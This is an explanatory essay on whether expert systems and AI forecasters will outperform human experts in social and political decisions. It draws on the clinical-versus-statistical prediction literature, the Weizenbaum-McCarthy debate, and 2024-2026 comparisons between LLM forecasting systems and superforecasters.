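# Will expert systems outperform human experts in social and political decisions, and what control would people keep?

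## The claim, its premises and what it means to do better

Governments, courts and public agencies use computer systems to predict events, estimate risks and, increasingly, recommend what to do. Some people expect these systems to eventually make better social and political decisions than human experts, leaving human judgement useful only for choosing goals. Lawyers and computer scientists were already arguing about a version of this claim in the 1970s. The claim is easier to test in parts, because good evidence for one part is often no evidence for another.

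A minister of education who must decide whether to ban phones in schools has to forecast events, such as whether parliament will pass the ban and whether the teachers' union will refuse to enforce it. She also has to predict the ban's effects, meaning the difference in pupils' test scores, sleep or bullying with and without it. Given a goal and those predictions, she has to choose an action, which might be a full ban, a ban during lessons or no ban. Somebody also has to set the goal. If a ban raises test scores slightly but cuts children off from their parents during the day, whether it is a good policy depends on how much weight each of those effects gets.

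People can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another. A political journalist can correctly give the bill a 90% chance of passing in parliament without learning anything about whether the ban would help anyone learn algebra. Everyone will see how the vote turns out. Measuring the effect of the ban means comparing what happens with it to what would happen without it, and the country can observe only one of these.

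### What an expert system is

An expert system is a computer system that gives forecasts, recommendations or decisions which a human expert would otherwise give. In the 1970s and 1980s the phrase usually meant a program that reached conclusions by applying rules. Programmers interviewed specialists and wrote down what they knew as rules such as "if a school has nowhere to lock phones away, expect teachers to stop enforcing the ban". But some people used the phrase more broadly even then, and a writer in the magazine Computers and People (1987) counted chess programs as expert systems.

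People can build a statistical model without such interviews. They collect past cases, use a computer to find the weights that best link the facts of each case to its outcome, and apply the same weights to predict the outcome of a new case. Large language models (LLMs) are a more recent kind of AI system, which developers train on very large amounts of text and which people can ask for forecasts and advice in ordinary language. With a statistical model of exam results, the minister gets an answer to one narrow question, and she can see which question it is. If she instead asks an LLM whether to ban phones in schools, she may get a forecast, an estimate of the effects and a recommendation in a single paragraph, and the recommendation may rest on a weighting of test scores against freedom that nobody stated.

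How the output is used matters as much as how the system produces it. In decision support, the system advises and a person decides, as when the system drafts advice on the ban and the minister accepts or rejects it. An automated decision takes effect without a person having made it, as when pupils with diabetes apply to keep their phones and the system itself grants or refuses each request.

### Scoring forecasts

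"Better" has a fairly exact meaning for events that clearly either happen or do not. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the minister's adviser gives the bill an 80% chance and it passes, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it fails, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. An adviser who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens, so anyone with an average above 0.25 would have done better by always saying 50%.

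The error is squared so that a forecaster does best by stating the true probability. If an event has probability p and she states q, her expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). She cannot change p(1 − p), which is the uncertainty in the event itself, and the other term is zero only when q = p. Stating more or less confidence than the probability warrants therefore worsens her expected score.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events occur. Suppose parliament considers twenty bills and passes ten. One adviser gives every bill a 50% chance. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't show which bills are more likely to pass. Her Brier score, on which lower is better, is 0.25. Her colleague gives ten bills an 80% chance, of which eight pass, and the other ten a 20% chance, of which two pass. He is also perfectly calibrated, but he scores 0.16 because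 he separates the likely bills from the unlikely ones.

This helps the minister less as she moves away from forecasting. To check a prediction about what the ban does, she would ideally introduce it in some schools picked at random and compare them with the rest. A choice of action is better when it does more to achieve the goal, so two people with different goals can disagree about who chose well, even given the same results. There is no score for the goal itself. Whether a system does better also depends on whom it is compared with. A system that beats the average official may still lose to the best forecasters, or to an official who has the system's advice.

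### The argument in five premises

Put as strongly as its supporters could wish, the argument runs as follows.

1. Expert systems will forecast social and political events at least as well as the best human experts.
2. They will predict the effects of policies at least as well.
3. Better predictions make better decisions.
4. People who may overrule the system make its decisions worse on the whole.
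5. People can set the goals, and goals can stand apart from the means of reaching them.

Therefore human judgement survives only in setting goals.

Premise 4 is more important to the argument than it seems. Someone who accepts everything the argument claims about prediction can still hold that the minister should read the system's advice and then decide for herself, because a second look does no harm. But if premise 4 is true, her overrides do more harm than good on the whole, so giving her the final say makes decisions worse. The qualifier "on the whole" matters because she could lose a little on most of her overrides and make up for all of it by preventing one disaster.

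People keep only the job of choosing the goals, and that depends on premise 5. Suppose a minister tells a system to cut phone use in schools and leaves the means to it. The system must decide whether teachers may search bags or keep a child's phone for a week. Many parents would say these are questions about what a school owes a child as well as about means. If such questions come up everywhere, whoever chooses the means also chooses some of the goals.

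### McEvoy's case for using AI in government

In a 2019 paper, Fiona McEvoy made a careful case for using AI in political decisions. She starts from the premise that officials who decide for other people owe them the best decision they can reach with reasonable effort. She argues that this duty also covers how officials decide, so they must adopt a provably better method if one exists, unless there is an overriding reason not to. She draws on the political philosopher Jason Brennan, who holds that it is presumptively unjust to take away people's liberty or property, or to seriously harm their prospects, through incompetent decisions.

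Much of McEvoy's evidence concerns human error. After researchers looked at 1,662 schools in Pennsylvania and found that the best were usually small, the Gates Foundation put $1.7 billion into creating small schools, in some cases by splitting large ones. Nobody had checked the worst schools, which also tended to be small, because results vary more when a school has few pupils. She also cites the scare over Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples in the 1980s. Press reports of tumours in rodents frightened the public, which led to more reports, and the maker withdrew a product that later research found to carry at most a very small risk. A minister who wants to ban phones after a month of alarming headlines might be making the same mistake. McEvoy adds that simple formulas have a long record of matching or beating experts' predictions, and that a computer does not get tired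 or hungry.

These cases show that officials need help, but they are weaker evidence that officials need a machine to judge for them. An analyst with a spreadsheet could have spotted the small-schools mistake in an afternoon. McEvoy concedes that systems can pick up bias from their data and their builders, and she says the duty arises only when engineers have produced a system that is both accurate and ethically sound.

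Her conclusion is milder than one might expect from her premises. She wants AI to be a "chief consultant" to government, which officials must consult and take seriously. She says she is not arguing, at this stage, for systems to take over human government. Her proposal is a form of decision support, which doesn't require anything like premise 4.

The harder problem for her is how anyone would know that the system had done better. She suggests computer simulations of what would have happened under other choices, but admits that people would still disagree about which outcome was best. Some might see closer ties with a formerly hostile state as a step towards peace, for example, and others as a betrayal of allies. She answers that the system only has to improve on what small groups of people would have proposed, and that where nobody can tell whether it chose the best option, nobody can easily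 show that it did meaningful damage either. But the duty arose from *provable* superiority, so there is no duty if nobody can tell good results from bad. Her argument works best for decisions whose results people can measure and agree to value, which covers part of the phone ban and little of foreign policy.

### Decisions that should never be a computer's

McEvoy assumes that a system should be used if it is good enough. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejected this in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist by turning a user's typed remarks into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists saw it as the beginning of automatic therapy. He came to think that people should not give computers certain decisions,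 such as a judge's ruling, however capable computers become.

He did not rest this on any weakness in the machines. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) quotes Weizenbaum as granting that computers can make judicial decisions and may sometimes reach correct ones, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes more of the same passage, which adds the more cautious argument that since nobody *now* knows how to make computers wise, nobody ought *now* to give them tasks that demand wisdom. If someone built a wise computer, this second argument would lapse but the first would still stand.

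John McCarthy, who led the artificial intelligence project at Stanford University, wrote a hostile review, and he and Weizenbaum exchanged replies in April 1976. They argued mostly about psychotherapy, but the reasoning applies equally to judges. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum repeated that he saw no limit to the intelligence a computer might attain, but argued that because a computer acquires its knowledge of the world differently from a person, its intelligence must remain alien to some human affairs. He also thought that a patient in machine therapy would learn to regard himself as an object, and that even a cure would not justify this. A defendant judged by a machine might object on the same grounds.

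McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, answered that people who cannot see, hear or speak arrive at views of the world surprisingly similar to other people's, even though their experience differs enormously. He added that when a program gives wrong answers, the fault lies in the assumptions someone put into it, not in rationality itself. One question he proposed for a public debate was whether it could be immoral to try to write a program for psychiatric treatment if its makers took medicine's usual precautions in testing for benefits and side effects. He knew of no such program that he would support, and thought work on one premature.

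McCarthy's analogy is weak. A deaf and blind child has a human body and grows up among people who feed, teach and love her, and a computer has none of that. His request for tests is more reasonable, because an objection that no test result could affect needs a separate reason, and the word "alien" only names the difference. Ten years later, in *Reply to Weizenbaum* (1986), he still placed no limit on how well programs might eventually understand people, though he called this "just an opinion". He expected the error of trusting an expert system too much to be "rudely corrected". That may be true of a chess program, whose mistakes lead to lost games, but if a system wrongly recommends the phone ban, the minister could go ten years without finding out.

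In *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*, the lawyer Anthony D'Amato (1977) described a thought experiment in which people still establish the facts of a case, with a jury if need be, and type them into a computer that holds the facts and results of thousands of earlier cases. The computer runs a regression, a statistical method for finding which facts go with which results, and returns a number. The plaintiff wins if the number is above zero, and the defendant wins if it is below. A number close to 1 means that the law is almost wholly on the plaintiff's side. A higher court could review every case that falls between −0.05 and 0.05, and the legislature could have the computer reprogrammed whenever it disliked a line of results. D'Amato would have started with dry procedural matters, such as which state's law applies. He thought criminal trials were the worst place to start, partly because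 a computer, unlike a jury, cannot acquit in defiance of the law.

D'Amato argued that Weizenbaum gave too little weight to cost, because most people who need a therapist cannot afford one and banning the computer would leave them with nothing. He admitted that this argument does not apply to courts, where the parties do not pay the judge. There, he hoped computers would make decisions more consistent. He asked what exactly people would lose without human judgement, and whether "human judgement" is a polite name for discretion or bias, as when a judge unknowingly favours deferential litigants.

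Consistency is an odd standard for "better". A regression fitted only to past rulings can apply the judges' habits more evenly than they did, but it cannot show that those habits were wrong. One of D'Amato's own examples illustrates the problem. Wisconsin's courts had long applied the law of the place where an accident happened. Then a case arose in which everyone involved, including the insurer, came from Wisconsin, but the accident had happened in Nebraska, where the law would probably have denied the injured passenger any damages. Wisconsin's supreme court overturned its precedents and applied Wisconsin law. A computer that followed those precedents would have applied Nebraska law, and by the standard of consistency it would have been right.

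Weizenbaum distinguished deciding from choosing. According to the summary in Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, deciding is a computation that someone can in principle program, while choosing is the product of judgement and involves things such as emotion that have no place in a calculation. This looks like premise 5, in which people choose the goals and computers decide the means, but Weizenbaum also reserved some decisions about means for people. A judge, for example, applies laws that others have made, which the five-premise argument would count as deciding the means, and he still wanted the judge to be a person.

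Even if all five premises were true, it would remain unclear who has the right to hand the decisions over. The minister holds her power on behalf of voters, and it may not be hers to give away, even to a system that would use it better. This is a question of legitimacy, the right to make decisions that bind others, and accuracy may not settle it. It would also be unclear whether people could keep control of the goals for long. D'Amato counted on a legislature to reprogram his computer when its rulings went wrong, which requires legislators who can still recognise a wrong ruling after years in which no person has had to make rulings. By 1972 Weizenbaum had warned, in a passage Berry also quotes, that once no human is responsible for the machine's output, people are left with "no basis on which one can challenge" it.

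## Why simple formulas often beat expert judgement

The evidence for premise 1, that systems will forecast at least as well as the best experts, starts before electronic computers existed. In a study that the Illinois parole board published in 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess tried to predict which prisoners would do well on parole. For each of 3,000 men, he took 21 facts, such as age, type of crime and number of earlier offences, and counted those that experts considered favourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. They did slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure, and they left a sizable share of the cases undecided. Grove and Meehl knew of no earlier study that compared the two ways of predicting behaviour (*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction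 Procedures*, 1996).

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about twenty such comparisons in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In clinical prediction, a person weighs up the facts in his or her head, whether or not that person works in a clinic. In statistical prediction, a fixed procedure such as an equation or a points table turns the facts into a prediction, and the same facts always give the same result. In every study the statistical method did at least as well as the experts. (Meehl had scored one study for the experts, but its statistics turned out to contain an error.)

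A 1943 study compared college counsellors' predictions of new students' grades with those of an equation that used only school grades and one aptitude score. The equation did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men, even though the counsellors had more information. They had each student's school grades, several aptitude scores, the results of a personality test and an eight-page form about hobbies and home life, and they also interviewed the student.

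Meehl's book annoyed many clinicians, who ran more comparisons. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 of these studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas clearly won in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%. In an earlier count of the 136, Grove and Meehl gave 64 to the formulas and 8 to the experts, with 64 ties. A win required a difference about as large as that between 50% and 60% of predictions right.

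The experts had at least as much information as the formula in every study, and more in most. Their experience and training made almost no difference. The eight studies in which the experts did better had no subject or profession in common, so Grove and Meehl attributed those results to chance and to the experts' extra information. They also thought it fair to count ties as wins for the formula, because formulas usually cost less. Lower cost may be a reason to choose a formula, but premise 1 is about accuracy, and the formulas tied with the experts on accuracy as often as they beat them.

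The studies also come from settings that suit formulas. Parole boards and admissions offices see the same kind of case many times, and someone later records how each one turned out. A minister could use a formula to predict which pupils will drop out of school, but would struggle to find one that predicts whether parliament will ban phones, because few parliaments have voted on enough phone bans to base one on.

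### A formula made from the expert's own habits

Suppose an inspector visits schools before a phone ban and predicts what percentage of pupils will still use phones in lessons. She usually starts at 10%, adds 10 points if the school has nowhere to lock phones away, and adds another 10 if the head teacher opposes the ban. But she doesn't follow this rule exactly. For a school she would normally put at 20%, she might say 24% after a chaotic visit or 16% on a cheerful morning. An analyst fits an equation to 200 of her past predictions, without using data on what later happened in the schools. Her good and bad days roughly cancel out, so he gets back the rule she usually follows.

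Suppose the rule typically misses the true figure by 3 points, and her own predictions typically differ from the rule by 4. (Each typical figure here is the square root of the average squared difference.) If her differences from the rule have nothing to do with what happens in the schools, the squares add up, and her predictions typically miss by √(3² + 4²) = 5 points. The rule therefore predicts better than she does, even though the analyst took it entirely from her. But it also keeps her mistakes about what matters, so it adds 10 points for head teachers' opinions even if those opinions make no difference to how pupils behave.

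Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, worked out the conditions under which a formula built from a person's judgements will beat that person. He tried such formulas on 29 clinical psychologists who had used a personality test to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. The clinicians' judgements had an average correlation of 0.28 with the real diagnosis, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The formulas built from those judgements averaged 0.31. This small gain suggests that most of the clinicians' error came from something other than their inconsistency.

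Inconsistency can be a larger problem when many people share the work. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, who decide whether a defendant must put up money to get out of jail before trial. The study matched each of 22,361 cases with similar ones. The same magistrate gave similar cases the same ruling 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time, which the researchers describe as close to random guessing. Some of these differences may have been justified, since similar cases are not identical, but that applies to both figures and does not easily explain the gap between them. A defendant's chance of going home seems to depend heavily on which magistrate is on duty. Giving all 21 magistrates the same formula would remove that dependence, though it could also make them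 all wrong in the same way.

### Why the exact weights matter so little

The psychologist Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), argued that a formula can predict well even if nobody has worked out the best weights. The modeller puts all the facts on a common scale, gives each the same weight and adds them up. In many cases this predicts about as well as an equation with weights from regression, and better than the experts.

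Collins, in *Model complexity*, attributes this largely to a trade-off between two kinds of error. Equal weights produce a consistent error, called bias, because some facts matter more than others. Regression weights can produce a different error, called variance, because they partly reflect accidents in the cases the modeller used. If an analyst has data on only 40 schools, and three well-run ones happen to have a sports hall, regression may make sports halls a predictor of obedient pupils. Variance shrinks as the number of cases grows, so regression should do better with thousands of schools. Across the studies that Grove and Meehl reviewed, formulas with fitted weights did best, and plain sums of raw scores did less well.

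People can be good at noticing what matters in a case but poor at adding it up. One of Dawes's examples is a formula that subtracts how often a couple argues from how often they have sex. According to Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, 28 of 30 happy couples scored above zero, and later small studies pointed the same way. Somebody still had to think of counting those two things. In one early study of electroshock therapy, psychiatrists did much worse than a 30-item scale, but many of the items were themselves impressions from interviews.

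### The broken leg

Meehl himself described an important exception. Suppose a sociologist has an equation that gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. No sensible person would stick with the equation. The broken leg is enough to predict that he will stay home, even though broken legs are so rare that they may never have come up in the data.

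The inspector's rule beat her because her departures from it were unrelated to what happened in the schools. But if she adds 15 points because she has heard that the only cabinet for locking up phones burned down last night, she is likely to be right and the rule wrong. An analyst who averages out the effect of the inspector's moods also loses this kind of knowledge.

The Texas magistrates seem to have had many facts of this kind. In about 18% of cases, none of the simple formulas that best fitted a magistrate's rulings could reproduce the actual one. Manchanda and colleagues read the records of 100 such cases and found an explanation for all of them. Some forms contained mistakes. In other cases the magistrate knew about events in another county, or had heard details at the hearing that were not in the database. For example, two men were in the same category of family assault in the data.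 One had threatened a woman and slammed a car door on her ankle. The other had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their three-month-old child. Only the first was released without having to pay.

The researchers removed these cases before they tested how well simple rules describe each magistrate's rulings. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a short series of yes-or-no questions matched at least 85% of the remaining rulings. For a magistrate with the average share of removed cases, 85% of the remainder is only about 70% of all rulings. The researchers did not look at what defendants did after release, so the study cannot show whether the unexplained rulings were wise.

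Experts may also see exceptions to the formula where there are none. In most of the 136 studies, they had facts that the formula lacked, yet they rarely outperformed it. Either those facts were less useful than they looked, or the experts lost more through inconsistency than they gained from the facts. But these studies average over all cases, so spotting one real exception in 500 would hardly change an expert's average, even if that case mattered more than the other 499 together.

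A college can use both methods by adding the admissions committee's rating to its formula. The formula then combines the rating with the other facts about an applicant, giving it the weight that past cases show it deserves. Grove and Meehl thought that using both methods avoided the question, because when the formula favours an applicant and the committee does not, the college still has to admit or reject her. They are right that somebody must settle the disagreement, but that doesn't require ignoring either side.

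### Political experts

Parole and college grades are quite different from politics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting experts' forecasts of political and economic events, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). As Collins summarises the method in *Expert Political judgment*, each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining at the next election. The expert divided ten points among the three. Tetlock then scored the forecasts for calibration and for discrimination, which rewards giving high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that do not.

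The experts typically had a doctorate and about twelve years' experience. They barely did better than someone who gave every outcome a one-in-three chance, although they beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. Neither years of experience nor working in the field the question was about made a difference. Tetlock also tested mechanical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. He found no area in which the experts clearly beat even these crude rules, and more sophisticated statistical models did better still.

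How the experts thought did affect their accuracy. Tetlock called those who explained everything with one big idea hedgehogs, and those who drew on many smaller, sometimes conflicting ideas foxes. The foxes forecast better. When events surprised them, they changed their probabilities by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, while the hedgehogs changed theirs by only 19% and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. A formula built from a hedgehog's past forecasts would be more consistent than the hedgehog but would still rely on the same big idea.

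Later work was kinder to human forecasters. In the early 2010s IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, ran a tournament in which some amateurs forecast world events unusually well. People with a measured record at this level became known as superforecasters. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin reviewed the evidence on them in IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), an article for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They conclude that the best human forecasters beat the statistical models, even though the models had beaten the people Tetlock sampled. Models do well with plenty of clean, recent data on something stable, and most political questions lack at least one of these. If two coalition leaders fall out over the phone ban at dinner, a good forecaster can take that into account the next morning. A model of past votes can't. (Whether LLMs can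 is a separate question.)

It is less clear how much better the best forecasters are than experts. A widely repeated claim was that they had beaten intelligence analysts by 30%. IFP traced this to an unpublished paper that had combined the forecasters' answers by a better method than the analysts'. In a fair comparison the lead fell to 10%, small enough to be chance. Analysts also sometimes have decisive information that forecasters lack. American intelligence, presumably drawing on secret information, was calling the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine "notable" in early December 2021, but users of the public forecasting site Metaculus did not put it above 50% until mid-February.

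During the pandemic, a group of researchers called the Forecasting Collaborative tested whether social scientists could predict changes in society. More than 100 teams received historical data and forecast trends in areas such as prejudice, well-being, violence and political polarisation for each month from May 2020 to May 2021. *The limits of expert judgment* (Grossmann, Hutcherson and Varnum, 2023) reports that the teams were generally no more accurate than members of the public and often less accurate than simple statistical models.

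In this study, unlike in Tetlock's, knowing the subject helped. People who studied depression were better at predicting trends in it. Teams that mixed disciplines also tended to do better, as did teams that used past data and simple models. The social scientists were less confident than the public, which was reasonable given their results. The unusual year may have made the test especially hard on theories developed in normal times. But governments want forecasts most in unusual years. An education minister in May 2020, for example, needed to know right away how closed schools would affect teenagers.

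### What better systems could and could not fix

The Fragile Families Challenge, whose results the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, tested whether better methods and more data are enough to make predictions accurate. Researchers had followed more than 4,000 American families from the birth of a child and had collected almost 13,000 pieces of information on each family by the time the child was nine. The organisers invited other researchers to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They received predictions from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning, and scored them on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

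On a scale where 0% means no better than predicting the average for every family and 100% means perfect, the best entries scored about 20% for grades and material hardship and about 5% for the other four outcomes. Because the scale uses squared errors, a score of 20% means the typical miss was only about a tenth smaller than it would be if the average were predicted for every family. A simple statistical model using four facts about each family did almost as well as the best entries.

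A forecast can fail because somebody used the available facts badly, because nobody collected the right facts, or because the facts that matter did not exist yet. The Brier score helps to separate these causes because, on average, it equals the forecaster's own squared error plus the uncertainty in the event. Suppose 30% of pupils with a certain school record drop out. A forecaster who gives each of them a 50% chance of dropping out scores an average of (0.5 − 0.3)² + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25. A better formula would give each of them a 30% chance and score 0.21, the lowest average score that any method using only the school record can achieve for these pupils.

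She could forecast better with more facts. Suppose she learns which parents have lost their jobs, and this splits the pupils into two equal groups, one with a 10% chance of dropping out and one with a 50% chance. If she uses those figures, her average score falls from 0.21 to 0.17, so 0.21 was a limit only for someone who did not know about the jobs. But some of the remaining error cannot be removed by any system at the time of the forecast. For example, if a father will lose his job next spring because of a decision his employer has not made yet, no survey can record it today.

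It is hard to tell from a bad score which kind of failure caused it. When 160 teams use the same data and all do about equally badly, bad modelling is unlikely to be the only cause. The teams may have had too little data, since they could learn from only about half of the families. For a 2024 paper, Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families and found part of the explanation in things the surveys had not measured, including events after the children turned nine. Better records could have captured some of these, but a forecaster would have had to wait for others to happen.

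None of this helps the human expert, who faces the same unknown future. Premise 1 could be true of questions that nobody can answer well. If the best (lowest) possible score on a question is 0.20 and the minister's adviser already gets 0.22, a perfect system could improve on him by only 0.02. The minister might gain more from a ban that she can lift after a term if it goes badly.

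## AI systems against the best human forecasters of political events

Unlike a formula built from past cases, an LLM can use the evidence a human forecaster would use, such as yesterday's news, a party leader's speech or the history of similar bills. By late 2026, the best LLM-based forecasting systems were about as accurate as top human forecasters on questions resolved within a few months. This is better evidence for premise 1 than the record of simple formulas, but critics say the contests made the AI systems look better than they are.

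### How an AI system makes a forecast

Suppose the minister wants to know the chance that parliament will pass her bill by 31 March. She could ask a chatbot. A forecasting system uses the same kind of LLM, but a program called a scaffold takes it through a research process before it gives a probability.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) describes one of the most accurate systems, from a company called Cassi AI. The system first breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries. For the phone ban, the smaller questions might include whether the junior coalition party supports the bill and how many sitting days remain before the deadline. The system then collects articles and discards those that are old or irrelevant. Several LLMs make forecasts from the rest, and another LLM reads their reasoning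 and produces the final figure.

Many systems also look for a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. If 34 of the government's last 40 bills passed within as much time as she has left, a system can start at 85% and go lower because a coalition leader has just attacked the ban. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs its own AI forecasters, or bots, with a short standard prompt, printed in its *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026). The bot must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the answer could turn out to be no or yes. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly.

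In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, another company in the field, says he now thinks judgement matters less than he had believed. He used to expect LLMs to have weaker judgement because they have no first-hand experience of politics. But people often fall back on judgement, he explains, when a proper analysis would take too long, and an LLM can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

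When forecasts differ, their average gets a better Brier score than they do on average. Suppose one run of the system gives the bill a 60% chance, another gives it 90%, and the bill passes. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. A single forecast of 75% scores 0.0625, and lower is better. The gain of 0.0225 is the average squared distance of the two forecasts from their midpoint (0.15²), and it would be the same if the bill failed. Averaging therefore helps more when the forecasts disagree more. It can't remove a mistake they share, such as when every run relies on the same false report that the coalition has collapsed.

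Some developers then correct consistent errors in the system's probabilities. If events to which it gave 80% have happened 89% of the time, its forecasts have been too close to 50%. A method called Platt scaling turns each probability into odds, raises the odds to a power that fits past results, usually multiplies them by a constant, and turns them back into a probability. With a power of 1.5 and no constant, 80% (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 8 to 1, or 89%, and 20% becomes 11%. Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 in one of the Metaculus analyses that *AI Forecasting in 2026* brings together. The same review estimates that a good scaffold improves forecasts as much as about nine months of progress in the underlying LLMs, so a company that stops updating its LLM will soon lose that advantage.

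### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing test called ForecastBench. According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), it gives AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes from templates and public data. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots in a certain 30-day period than its recent average. The other half are market questions, which come from forecasting sites and from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability estimate. One was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties within four months.

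Systems join ForecastBench at different times, so they answer different questions, some harder than others. ForecastBench therefore adjusts for difficulty. On a market question, the difficulty is the market's squared error. Suppose the market probability that a bill will pass is 90%, and it passes. The market's error is 0.01, and a forecaster who said 80% has an error of 0.04, which is 0.03 worse. Now suppose the market probability for another bill is 40%, and it also passes. The market's error is 0.36, and a forecaster who said 50% has an error of 0.25. That is far larger than the first forecaster's error, but 0.11 better than the market's. For dataset questions, which have no market, the institute estimates difficulty from how well forecasters did on each question.

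The institute's human baseline is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. In October 2025 it had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 (lower is better), compared with 0.101 for the best LLM, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. The statistician Nate Silver had recently guessed that AI would need ten to fifteen years to match top forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen had guessed one or two. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in LLM scores in a straight line and projected that LLMs would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

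In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. The other systems had p-values of 0.14 to 0.16. A small or noisy sample can also produce a high p-value, so these results do not prove that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate. The institute said the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

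Cassi's system was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute thought this significant because market questions often concern events with no close precedent, whereas LLMs have an obvious advantage on dataset questions, where looking up a lot of data helps.

### People and bots on the same questions

In a series of contests called FutureEval, Metaculus has people and AI systems forecast the same questions. In the spring 2026 round, bots and ten of Metaculus's Pro Forecasters, whom it picks for their forecasting records, answered the same 99 questions. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, while the bots had the last 90 minutes and could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten bots for the AI team by their results on other questions, so that no bot could join the team through luck on these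 99.

The score for a yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the probability the bot team gave to what happened and p is the probability the Pros gave it. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The latest figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published in December. The last column of the table illustrates each average with an example.

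| Contest | Bot team's average score | If the Pros gave the actual outcome 70%, the bots gave it |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The Pros had a statistically clear lead in three of the first four contests but in neither of the last two. Individually, they still did better than the bots, with nine Pros beating every bot in spring and four doing so in summer. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, far behind a team of the best ten.

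The Metaculus Cup is a more open competition, in which hundreds of people and bots forecast the same events over about four months. The best AI system came third in the spring 2026 Cup. On 5 September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the summer Cup, the first time an AI system had won. The summer questions included the price of oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang, a hobbyist in Texas, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the winning bot. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), he beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

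The Cup is weaker evidence than FutureEval. Its entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters, and with hundreds of them the winner has probably been lucky as well as skilled. The scoring also rewards being closest for longest, which may favour a bot that can check the news every hour, day and night. The same caution about luck applies to the Preseen developer who turned $35 into $1.94 million on the betting site Kalshi in seven months, because people who lose their stake rarely get news coverage.

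### Were the people at their best?

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the July announcement. In *Not So Fast* (2026), it objected that AI systems, which improve every few months, were being compared with a human result from 2024. It also objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research shows that teams beat individuals. In an earlier article, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), the company had pointed out that about eight people answered each question, under time pressure, whereas a basic job for one of its clients has at least sixteen forecasters.

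The baseline's age is a problem mainly because GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters answered none of the same questions. Their scores can be compared only through older models that shared questions with each of them, and a small error in the adjustment can grow across these indirect comparisons. The institute concedes that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but does not seem to have published any results by early December.

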